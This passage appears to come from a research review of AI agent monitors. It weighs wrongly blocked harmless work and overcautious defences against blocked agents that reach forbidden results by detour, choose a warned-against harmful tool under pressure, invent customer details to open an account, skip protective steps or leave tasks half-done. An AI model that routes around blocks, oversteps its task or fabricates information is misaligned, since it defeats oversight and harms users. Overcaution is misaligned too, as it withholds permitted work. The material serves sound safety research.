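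General-purpose models can flag harmless actions even more often. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave models a photograph of a scene and a proposed action. If a power strip lies beneath a potted plant, for example, watering the plant is dangerous but moving the power strip is not. Gemini-2.5-Pro labelled 83% of the harmless cases as risky. When it checked an agent's plans step by step, it caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard partly to reduce such false alarms, but it still intercepted up to 31% of safe tasks in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Choi and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completes when EMBGuard monitors it.

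### When the agent needs instructions that look like an attack

Defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in what an agent reads, are a harder test. A simple defence is to ignore all instructions in web pages, emails and files, but agents need to follow some of them. A shop's checkout page may tell the agent to enter a code the shop has just emailed, and an agent that ignores this can't complete the purchase.

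Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* around this problem, covering shopping, software projects and daily errands. Every task contains at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow, and none can be planned completely in advance. The tasks take seven steps on average, about twice as many as those in AgentDojo. The table shows results for two agents. The completion figures come from runs without any attack, so every lost task was harmless.

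| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 72% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 27% | 70% | 0.7% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% | 28% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.7% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
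| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PromptGuard2, PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that scan what tools return before the agent reads it. PIGuard and ProtectAI rarely distinguish a helpful instruction from a planted one, so they remove information the agent needs. The other four defences restrict what the agent may do. Tool Filter removes the tools it judges unnecessary at the start, including some the agent later needs. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent has seen anything. Progent updates the agent's permissions during the task, but its mistakes accumulate until it has blocked nearly every useful tool. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, and it preserves the most work of the four.

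Attack rates are low partly because completion rates are low, since an agent that can do almost nothing can't do much for an attacker either. Whether DRIFT is worth using depends on the agent. If every task came under attack, DRIFT would prevent 37 successful attacks per 100 tasks with GPT-4o and lose 28 harmless tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, which many users would accept. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model that already resists nearly all of these attacks, it would prevent fewer than one successful attack per 100 tasks and lose about 44 tasks, or roughly 64 for each attack prevented.

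PromptGuard2 can lower task completion even when its flags are correct. With no attack, it barely reduces either agent's completion rate. Under attack, GPT-4o's completion rate falls from 56% without the defence to 21% with it. When PromptGuard2 correctly detects a planted instruction, it discards the tool's entire output, including the parts the agent needs, so the user's task fails.

These results are close to a worst case, because Li and colleagues designed every task to need the kind of flexibility that strict defences remove. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need it. CaMeL's zeros might also improve if a developer wrote good policies for it. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests other defences on the same tasks, leaves CaMeL out because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. For the attack figures, Li and colleagues mostly used a well-known attack that newer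 models may have seen in training. Attacks they adapted to the tasks raised the success rate against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.9% to 3%. Real attackers would keep adapting, so the figures understate what a defence could prevent.

Monitors can also misjudge an agent's attempts to work around an ordinary fault. In *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), agents made legitimate recoveries from tool failures 83% of the time without a monitor. When a second model reviewed their calls after a failure, it blocked most legitimate recoveries.

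### Lost work without any blocks

Agents may abandon harmless work even when nothing stops them. The learned rules in *AgentGuard* only advise a coding agent and don't intercept its actions or change its permissions. *AgentGuard* ran 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task combined ordinary steps with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Three reviewers judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them.

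| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some harmless work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Harmless work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and harmless work lost | 1 |

The rules caused the agent to leave harmless work undone in 55 runs. They made 129 runs safer and 7 less safe. In those 7, the agent did something abnormal that it had not done without the rules. Extra caution can therefore directly reduce safety, though in this experiment it improved safety far more often.

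Whether the rules reduced task completion depends on the definition of completion. The share of runs in which the agent finished all the harmless work fell from 49% to 42%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the share in which it also handled the planted problem correctly and did nothing abnormal rose from 22% to 35%. A benchmark that ignored how the agent reached its result would show only the drop, making the rules look worse than they were.

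The experiment favours the rules in another way, because every task contained a planted problem for them to catch. Such problems are rare in ordinary work, so the rules would have fewer chances to make a run safer. The agent might still abandon harmless steps, but the experiment didn't measure how often this happens in tasks without a planted problem. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

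### When no cost appears

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), which found that checking tool calls did not measurably reduce task completion. The study ran four models through 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Agents completed 70.2% of the tasks without a monitor, 70.8% when a monitor checked each tool call before it ran, and 71.3% when blocked agents could also revise their plans. Monitoring with plan revision cut the share of runs with an unsafe action from 10.6% to 7.1%.

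The agents may have completed too few tasks for any loss to show, since a wrong block can't ruin a task that would have failed anyway. It is unclear how many they completed, because the paper gives completion rates of 70% to 71% in its text but 34% to 38% in a figure caption. The two would agree if about half of the scenarios were harmless and the text counted only those, while the figure counted all of them, but Verma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

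The other explanation, which fits whichever completion rate is right, is that the monitor made few wrong blocks. The basic check had a false positive rate of 2.2%. If every wrong block ruined its task, the completion rate would fall by about 1.5 points from a baseline of 70%, or 0.8 points from 36%. Neither drop would be detectable, because with 1,600 runs in each condition, differences smaller than about 3 points are hard to tell from chance. A stricter monitor that wrongly blocked 20% of harmless tasks would have lowered completion by about 14 points at the higher baseline and 7 at the lower, and the experiment would probably have detected even the smaller drop.

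The studies that found large losses also found some small ones. AgentSpec intercepted 3.4% of the robot's safe tasks and lowered completion by about one point. PromptGuard2 lowered completion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than two points when there were no attacks. But both prevented less harm than most of the stricter defences, and the monitor that Verma and colleagues tested failed to prevent two thirds of the unsafe runs.

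At a wrong-block rate of 2.2% per call, a task with 50 checked calls would have a 67% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent.

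## What agents do after a block, and whether it is riskier

After a block, an agent can stop and report the problem, propose the same action again, or try a substitute action. Stopping has risks when a task is half done. But whether blocks make an agent more dangerous depends mainly on how often it tries a substitute and what the substitute does.

### Blocked agents keep working

Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to see how coding agents cope with security restrictions common in companies. It applies three levels of restriction to 89 terminal tasks. At the open level, the agent has administrator rights and full network access, and can write anywhere in the file system. The middle level removes the administrator rights. The strictest level also limits the network to a list of approved sites and makes most of the file system read-only. Twelve agents, each a model with its own supporting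 software, attempted every task three times at each level.

The operating system enforced the restrictions, and an agent found out about them only when a command failed, for example because a request to a site outside the list returned an error.

Seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level because they required something it forbade. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 could be solved within the rules. The table shows how the runs on those 82 ended.

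| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

At the strictest level, early stops account for only about 4% of the extra failures, compared with 59% for timeouts and 37% for wrong solutions. This suggests that blocked agents did not tend to give up, but the table probably understates how often they did. A failed run counts as an early stop only if it was among the quickest tenth of runs on its task, so an agent that tried several alternatives and then reported that it could not finish would count as having produced a wrong solution.

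Most of the drop in success came from 32 tasks for which the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strictest policy. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it barely changed. The agents kept more than three quarters of their usual success rate on the 32 tasks by finding other solutions that the policy allowed. Their successful runs on these tasks used 70% more tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for, than successful runs by the same agents at the open level.

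Agents also hit the same restriction repeatedly. About a third of the runs at the strictest level had at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections, while runs that hit the privilege limit averaged 1.4 blocked actions. Some of the repeated connections may have come from software that retries automatically, not from the agent's decisions.

To find out where the extra effort went, the researchers read 200 runs in which one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on two tasks at the strictest level. The median cost of a run had roughly tripled on both tasks, and they attributed 97% of the increase to the agent building another route to the result. Success held at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Only a few cheap runs ended soon after a block.

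A developer can't assume that one agent's reaction to blocks predicts another's. At the strictest level, Grok 4.5's success rate on the 82 solvable tasks fell by 2.4 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 13.5. But Grok 4.5's average cost over all 89 tasks rose by 167%, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.

These restrictions differed from a monitor's errors because they applied consistently, whereas a monitor that wrongly blocks an action may allow it a moment later in slightly different words. The study also did not measure harm. The operating system checked every program the agents started, so no substitute could break the restrictions themselves. But nobody examined whether the substitutes caused other problems, such as making a project depend on less trustworthy software.

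Agents also tend to persist after failures that don't involve a block. *Failure as a Process (2026)*, a study of command-line coding agents, found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the agent's error became unrecoverable. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself (2025)* proposes that agents have a strong bias towards completing actions instead of recognising when to withdraw, and suggests giving them an explicit option to quit. If that is right, an agent will usually look for another route when a monitor blocks one.

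### Refusals and breakdowns

Agents in Boundary-Bench had no easy way to tell a security policy from a broken connection. This probably affected what they did next, because Lian and colleagues found that agents respond to the stated reason for a failure. They gave nine models 35 everyday requests in which the first tool call failed but another tool could produce the same result. When the models were told that policy forbade the result, they produced it anyway in an average of 16% of runs (3% to 30%, depending on the model). When they were told of a technical fault, they used the other tool in an average of 44% of runs (17% to 67%).

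Switching tools after a fault is the correct response, so the higher figure isn't evidence of misconduct. But the models behaved in much the same way when the message gave no reason. If a monitor blocks an action without explaining why, the agent is therefore likely to treat the block as a fault and look for another tool.

Agents usually notice a failure when the tool reports it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures (2026)* put six models through 1,920 trials with faulty tools. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Most kinds of fault did not clearly reduce the agents' ability to recover, but a missing tool did. Agents recovered from it in 40% of trials, compared with a baseline of 63%, the rate at which two runs without any fault agreed with each other. A tool that a monitor blocks on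 every attempt is much like a missing tool to the agent.

### Prevented and displaced harm

Blocking a harmful action does not prevent harm if the agent then reaches the same result, or one equally bad, through another action. A count of blocked actions includes these cases, so it overstates how much harm a monitor prevents.

Lian and colleagues rated some scenarios as high-risk, such as exposing customer records or switching off a security control. In these scenarios, the software refused the first call every time, yet the nine models still produced the forbidden result in 20% of runs. The refusals therefore prevented only about 80% of the harm, although a log of first calls would show that every one was blocked.

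Wrong blocks raise a further possibility, because they have no harm to prevent and the substitute may create some. Suppose a monitor blocks *H* harmful actions, and a share *δ* of that harm is displaced. It also makes *W* wrong blocks, and a share *ω* of them leads to a new harm of the same severity. Then

net harm prevented = *H* (1 − *δ*) − *W ω*.

In the earlier invented example, the monitor stops 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. If 20% of the harm is displaced, the monitor prevents 72 harms, and its wrong blocks cancel that benefit once more than about 7% of them lead to an equally serious harm. Without displacement, the threshold would be 9%. Because wrong blocks far outnumber correct ones, *ω* can matter more than *δ*, even though most studies of blocked agents examine displacement.

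A monitor can also check the substitute action, and this works when the check is complete. When Lian and colleagues had the software record each forbidden result and refuse any later call that would produce it, displacement fell to zero, as the design guarantees. In a small test with real software, a policy covering every tool that could produce the forbidden result prevented it in all 60 runs, although agents attempted it in about half of them.

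This defence needs a monitor that can recognise the result whichever tool produces it, and it makes a wrong block more damaging. If the monitor mistakenly forbids a harmless result and remembers the decision, the agent loses every safe way to reach that result for the rest of the session.

### Blocking 94% of violations without making tasks safer

*The Verifier Tax* is the experiment people most often cite for displaced harm. Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, and another language model plays the customer. The agent must follow written rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order, and it succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

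An agent can reach that state while breaking the rules, so the researchers divided successes into safe and unsafe ones. A success was unsafe if the agent skipped an identity check, made an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, or used information it had made up. A script checked each conversation's records for these violations.

The experiment compared three designs. In the first, the agent worked alone. The second added a planner, which suggested the next step, and a monitor with general instructions. The third also gave the monitor the company's rules. The same small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, filled every role in a given run. After a block, the agent received the monitor's criticism and could revise its proposal. If the monitor rejected three proposals in one turn, the last one ran anyway, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 monitored conversations.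 Each design was run three times with each model on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

The table compares the agent alone with the design in which the monitor knew the company's rules.

| Model and setting | Alone: tasks completed | Alone: completed safely | Monitored: tasks completed | Monitored: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
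| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the retail setting, the monitor for GPT-OSS-20B stopped 94% of the proposals that broke the rules, but only 0.6% of tasks ended in a safe success. The monitor can't have caused this low figure, because the same agent completed no retail tasks safely when it worked alone. The figure is therefore not evidence that the agent responded to each block by finding another unsafe route. Monitoring did not reduce safe completion in any row of the table. The largest change was an increase from 0.7% to 4.7% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, and results varied enough between runs that even this may be chance.

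Most of the violations involved invented information. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, the agent used at least one identifier or other detail that it had made up. In one conversation, a customer was reluctant to share identifying information, so the agent made up details, which the simulated shop accepted, and gained access to an account. No monitor was running, so this example shows an agent doing something worse when a customer's reluctance, rather than a monitor's block, kept it from proceeding properly.

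Invented details also got past the monitors, partly because the researchers had instructed them to approve every call that only searched for data, since an agent has to search to find out who a customer is. The monitors also had no reliable way to trace where an identifier came from. This may explain how a monitor could stop 94% of the violations it was judging and still leave nearly all the completed tasks unsafe. Violations that a monitor never checks for would have happened anyway, so they aren't displaced harm.

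The recovery figures need a similar comparison. Sah and colleagues report that, after an intervention, agents completed at best about a quarter of their tasks, and only about 6% in GLM-4-9B's retail conversations. Yet only 21.3% of conversations without a rejection or tool error succeeded, and the rate for those with a rejection but no tool error was 18.7%, less than three points lower. Only 7.7% of conversations with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and errors, so blocks may not have caused even these differences.

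Blocked agents seldom repeated the rejected proposal. After a single rejection, the monitor accepted the next proposal in more than 95% of cases. Some of the new proposals were clearly better, such as asking the customer for identification. Others may have been unsafe in ways the monitor didn't recognise, and the published totals do not show how many were of each kind.

The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Monitored agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents working alone. Wrong blocks contributed to this increase, but the planner and the routine check on every action did too, so a monitor that never blocked anything would still have caused much of it.

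Later accounts have overstated the result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists among its main claims that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely, which the table above does not support. The survey does warn that no independent team has replicated the 94% and 5% figures. It also mentions another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. No monitor blocked the agent's actions on that benchmark, so a low rate of safe completion can come from the agent alone.

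### When the safe tool keeps failing

Experiments in which a tool breaks provide better evidence of dangerous substitutes. In one such experiment, *Recovery Gone Too Far* (2026), as summarised by Lian and colleagues, agents often turned to a replacement tool after an ordinary fault, such as a service temporarily refusing further requests. Whether the replacement was acceptable depended on circumstances that the agent could have checked. For instance, an operation that is harmless on the agent's own work might delete a colleague's. In scenarios where the replacement was risky, agents overstepped the limits of their task between 23% and 97% of the time.

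The upper end of that range is alarming, but in these scenarios a natural replacement for the blocked action happened to be dangerous. The figures therefore describe what agents do in such situations, and a developer would also need to know how often those situations arise in ordinary work.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) made the choice more explicit. It gave each model two simulated tools that could do the same job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned the model not to use the harmful tool and described the consequences of using it. Every valid call to the safe tool returned an error message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool, not to anything the model had done. The benchmark then put the model under pressure, for example with a deadline or a shortage of resources. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security,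 and AI systems that copy or deploy themselves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the harmful tool under pressure, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest scores. All the models chose the harmful tool less often without pressure, so repeated failure is only part of the explanation. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

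The scores from Sehwag and colleagues show that an agent may use a dangerous tool despite an explicit warning once the safe tool has stopped working. An overcautious monitor could create the same situation by repeatedly blocking the safe tool and failing to block the dangerous one. The scores do not estimate how often current agents cause harm, because the researchers designed these situations to expose bad tendencies and the models date from 2025.

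Which step fails also matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied tasks that include a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before sending it out. When they made the protective step fail, the agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16.5%. When they introduced faults at random instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, or 3.6%. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a benchmark that scored only the final result would have counted those 39 as successes.

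This suggests that some wrong blocks are much more dangerous than others. Wrongly blocking a download may waste some of the agent's time, but wrongly blocking a backup and then allowing the edit it was meant to protect removes a safeguard from an otherwise safe task. A monitor that judges each action separately could easily make this mistake, for instance if copying a sensitive file looks more suspicious than editing it. But Ma and colleagues tested faults, not monitors, so nobody knows how often this happens.

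These results come from experiments with faults rather than blocks, so they are probably too pessimistic about monitors that explain their decisions. Unlike a broken tool, a stated refusal gives the agent a reason to think its goal is improper, and the models that Lian and colleagues tested were much less likely to look for another route after one. The fault experiments are more relevant to silent blocks, which an agent may mistake for breakdowns. They may also be relevant when a monitor gives a plainly wrong reason, since an agent could take the refusal for a malfunction, but none of these studies tests that case.

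### Evidence that agents find safer paths

Supporters of blocking say that a blocked agent usually reconsiders and finds a safer path or asks for help. Several results support part of this claim. After a stated refusal, the models in the study by Lian and colleagues left the forbidden result alone in 70% to 97% of runs. The agents in Boundary-Bench, which were given no explanation, still completed most of the tasks they would normally have completed while staying within the restrictions.

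*MuninAI (2026)*, a research assistant that searches for sources and writes answers, is a smaller example. Its developers tested it with outside access switched off, so a guard rejected its attempts to reach the web. When at least one tool call failed on a question, the assistant still answered 96.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. After a failed call, it could retry, use another source, or write an answer from what it had already found. The last option is hardly dangerous in itself, but these rates don't measure whether the answers were correct. An assistant that always answers may not show when it lacked the evidence to do so.

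Agents also ask for help after a block, though the evidence for this is more examples than rates. In one airline conversation from Sah and colleagues, a customer wanted a full refund for a basic ticket and said they had bought it ten hours earlier. The booking record showed that the refund period had passed. The agent was about to issue the refund anyway when the monitor rejected the call and cited the rule. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer objected, and transferred the case to a human. Monitor designers hope for this outcome, and here it followed a correct block that gave a specific reason.

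An agent is most likely to choose a safer action when the system helps it find one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that steers the model to a permitted tool call while the model is still writing it, so the agent never has to recover from a refusal. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results support guiding agents, but they provide little evidence about what agents do when a monitor blocks a call without offering an alternative.

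The most persuasive evidence for blocking comes from studies that count harmful outcomes over whole runs, because their totals include any harm an agent causes by other means after a block. Monitoring with plan revision cut unsafe runs by about a third in the experiment by Verma and colleagues, and RoboSafe prevented most of the harm from dangerous instructions to robots. Neither reduction would have been so large if blocked agents had routinely turned to equally harmful actions.

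Both results come from tests in which danger is far more common than in ordinary work. RoboSafe's reduction, for instance, was measured only on dangerous instructions, so RoboSafe had many harms to prevent and no harmless work to disrupt. In the formula, such a test measures *H* (1 − *δ*) and leaves out *W ω*. A monitor can easily pass it and still do harm in a deployment where nearly everything it blocks is harmless.

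### The missing evidence on wrong blocks

To measure *ω*, a study would have to observe what agents do after a monitor stops a harmless action and record any harm that follows. The table shows how close existing experiments come to doing this.

| Experiment | What stopped the agent | Was the stopped action harmless? | Harm measured afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidovich and colleagues | Restrictions in the operating system | Not assessed | No |
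| Sah and colleagues | A monitor | Sometimes | Yes, but not separately for wrong blocks |
| Lian and colleagues, refusals | A stated policy | No | Yes |
| Lian and colleagues, second model as reviewer | A monitor's mistakes | Yes | No |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Faults in a safe tool | Yes | Yes, with simulated tools |
| Ma and colleagues | Faults, some aimed at protective steps | Yes | Yes |

Only the reviewer experiment isolates wrong blocks. After a technical fault, a second model reviewed each of the agent's calls, with instructions to allow a change of tools. It still blocked 88% of them, and the share of runs in which the agent recovered fell from 83% to 9%. Wrong blocks can therefore prevent useful work. The experiment can't show whether they also lead to harm, because each scenario offered only one other tool that could produce the result, which left the agents little opportunity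 to try something riskier.

A more informative experiment would randomly block harmless actions in tasks with both a safe and a risky alternative, then compare the harm in those runs with that in identical runs without blocks. Researchers have already interrupted agents at random, but they counted completed tasks rather than harmful actions.

Results from correct blocks are a poor guide to *ω* and probably overestimate it. When a monitor correctly blocks an attempt to expose customer records, any other action that achieves the same goal is harmful by definition. When it wrongly blocks a package install, the goal is harmless, so most other ways of reaching it are harmless too. Harm can come only from side effects of the new route, a safeguard the agent skips, or what the agent does if it abandons the goal.

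Suppose agents take another route after 16% to 44% of wrong blocks, as the nine models did on average after refusals and faults. The monitor in the invented example would then do more harm than good through these substitute routes alone if roughly 16% to 45% of them caused harm as serious as the harm it prevents. That seems unlikely for ordinary work. But the example assumes that one action in a thousand is harmful. If the figure were one in ten thousand, the monitor would prevent a tenth as much harm while making about the same number of wrong blocks, and the threshold would fall to roughly 2% to 4% of substitute routes.

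## Tasks stopped partway through

A blocked agent can also cause harm without trying anything else. If the run ends at the block, the steps the agent has completed stay in place and the rest never happen. This leaves the task partly done, which may be worse than either not starting or finishing. Judging by Boundary-Bench, agents seldom stop early by themselves, but a run can also end when time runs out or when the agent reaches the pipeline's limit on denials.

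Stopping a task partway through can lower safety because the safety of an action often depends on the action after it. Switching off a fire alarm for maintenance is safe only if somebody switches it back on.

### Moving a database in five steps

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent plans five steps:

1. Pause writes, so that customers can view their accounts but can't place orders or change anything.
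2. Copy the data to the new server.
3. Switch the website over to the new database.
4. Restore writes.
5. Delete the old copy.

The pause keeps the copy accurate, since an order placed during copying might otherwise reach only the old server. All five steps are harmless if the agent completes the move. The table shows what remains after each step if the monitor wrongly blocks the next one and the run ends there.

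| Last completed step | What remains | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | The old database, working normally | Harmless |
| 1. Pause writes | An intact database that accepts no orders | Costly, and more so with every minute |
| 2. Copy the data | The same outage, plus a second copy of the customers' data | Costly, and dangerous if the copy is poorly protected or goes out of date |
| 3. Switch the website | A website that reads the new database but still accepts no orders | Costly, and confusing to repair because two servers now hold the data |
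| 4. Restore writes | A working shop and a leftover copy of the old data | Harmless at first and useful as a backup, but dangerous if everyone forgets it and an attacker finds it |

The copy left after step 2 could do the most damage. Suppose an engineer notices the outage and re-enables writes on the old server without knowing about the copy. The shop takes orders for a week. Someone then asks an agent to finish the move, and the agent resumes at step 3. The website switches to the copy, which lacks that week's orders, and step 5 deletes the only record of them.

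The harm from the outage depends on the service. A shop loses sales, but a hospital that can't record a patient's allergies may endanger the patient.

After the agent pauses writes, the monitor must allow four more steps. If each step is a single checked call and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1.6% with Anthropic's full monitor, which has a 0.4% false-positive rate, and 30% with its quick first stage, which has an 8.5% rate. If any block ended the run, about three quarters of these wrong blocks would leave customers unable to order.

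A wrong block is safest before the first step, but it then stops the whole task. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares each call with formally written rules. When the rules let agents read data but not change it, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the medical scenarios, the monitor blocked the early step that registers a patient, and most later calls then failed.

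### All steps or none

Database designers prevent partial states with atomic transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program commits them, and discards them all if something fails first. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, which commits only if its result meets the required conditions. Otherwise the system must undo or offset the intermediate effects.

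A database can offer this guarantee because it controls all the data involved. An agent may work for an hour across systems that belong to several companies, and no single program can hold back the changes in all of them. Long transactions can also make other users wait for the data.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) identifies as the model for several recent agent systems. A saga divides a long task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating step that reverses its effect. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If the monitor blocked step 4 of the database move, for example, the system would switch the website back, delete the new copy and restore writes on the old server.

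Compensation becomes harder as the task goes on. After step 4, new orders exist only on the new server, so going back requires copying them to the old server first. Deleting the old copy has no compensating step, which is a good reason to do it last. An overcautious monitor adds another difficulty because it also checks the compensating steps. Deleting the new copy looks as alarming as deleting the old one, so the monitor might block the repair.

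Another approach, called rollback, is to save checkpoints, or records of the system's state, and return to one after a failure. *Planarian* (2026) points out that a rollback has to cover local files, remote services and the agent's own context together. If it restored only the servers, the agent's context would still record that the website had switched over, and the agent might then delete the database that customers were using.

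Erasing an agent's whole context after a failure would also erase what it had learned from the failure. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rolls back the environment and the agent's record of the current attempt, but keeps general lessons from the abandoned steps. It raised average success on three benchmarks of long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether rollback also reduced harm.

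### Actions that cannot be undone

Some effects can't be rolled back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that payments, messages and deletions often can't be literally undone, because they change things the agent doesn't own. A company can refund a payment or send a correction, but it can't erase what a customer has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

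A pipeline can also hold such actions back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It queues the email and tells the agent that it has done so. If every booking succeeds, the system sends the email. If one fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

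Mohammadi and colleagues' system can't guarantee that several irreversible actions will either all happen or not happen at all. If a task ends with two payments to different companies, the first may go through and the second fail. They say this could be prevented only if the companies' own systems supported a shared commit procedure. Their system retries the second payment and, if that fails, records which payment went through.

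### Experiments with undoing agents' work

Mohammadi and colleagues ran two tests of Atomix. In the first, a GPT-4.1 agent attempted 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop while the researchers made 30% of its tool calls fail. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no stray effects, duplicates or unfinished repairs. The second test used a workflow that should have ended without an email, for example because a tool failed or a final check rejected the result. The researchers ran it 500 times with each method and counted the emails sent anyway.

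| Method | Clean successes with 30% of calls failing | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery system | At most 7% | 500 of 500 |
| Compensating steps (saga) | At most 7% | 400 of 500 |
| Return to checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |

Atomix and checkpoints differed by only one task in the first test, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The test is also weak evidence about wrong blocks, because Atomix retries failed calls, and a monitor that has blocked a call once will probably block it again. The email test is more relevant, since a rejection by a final check is much like a block. Holding the email back worked every time, and all the methods still delivered every email that should have gone out. But this result depends on developers labelling actions correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as reversible,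 Atomix wrongly sent it in 300 of 500 trials.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moves the monitor's decision to the end of the task. The agent works on a provisional copy of local files, and its messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. The monitor then judges the whole task before anything takes effect. In tests on 45 workflows that broke a policy, Cordon stopped all of them in time, while a set of existing defences stopped 14. Work resumed correctly after rollback in all 15 checks. With this design, a wrong block wastes the agent's work but leaves almost nothing half-done. It suits tasks whose effects can wait, but an agent often needs a real reply from one company before it can take the next step with another.

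Agents are poor at cleaning up without such help. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to book flights for three people and made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, even when its instructions explained how to recover. A separate program that logged each action and ran the compensating steps succeeded in two of three. With GPT-5.4, every method, including that program, failed all three times. Three attempts per method are too few to rank the methods, but the results give no reason to assume that a stronger model will clean up after a block.

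Automatic compensation can also do too much or too little. In one test, Perera and colleagues ran an earlier system, SagaLLM, on a task that couldn't be completed. They had to repair SagaLLM before they could run it, and once they removed its limits, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps. Their own program treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating step for it, which is wrong for a tool that sends email.

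Few developers have even these imperfect tools. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

### Partial states that nobody notices

Customers would soon report that a shop had stopped taking orders. But nobody would complain about a forgotten copy of the database, so it could stay exposed for years.

Agents often leave such problems behind even when no monitor interrupts them. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a step that safety requires the agent to take an "obligation", such as deleting an unencrypted copy of financial records or closing a debugging connection. In coding runs where the program worked as requested, agents using GLM-5.3 left an obligation unfulfilled 57% of the time and took a forbidden action 30% of the time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. Another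 model labeled the runs, so these figures are approximate.

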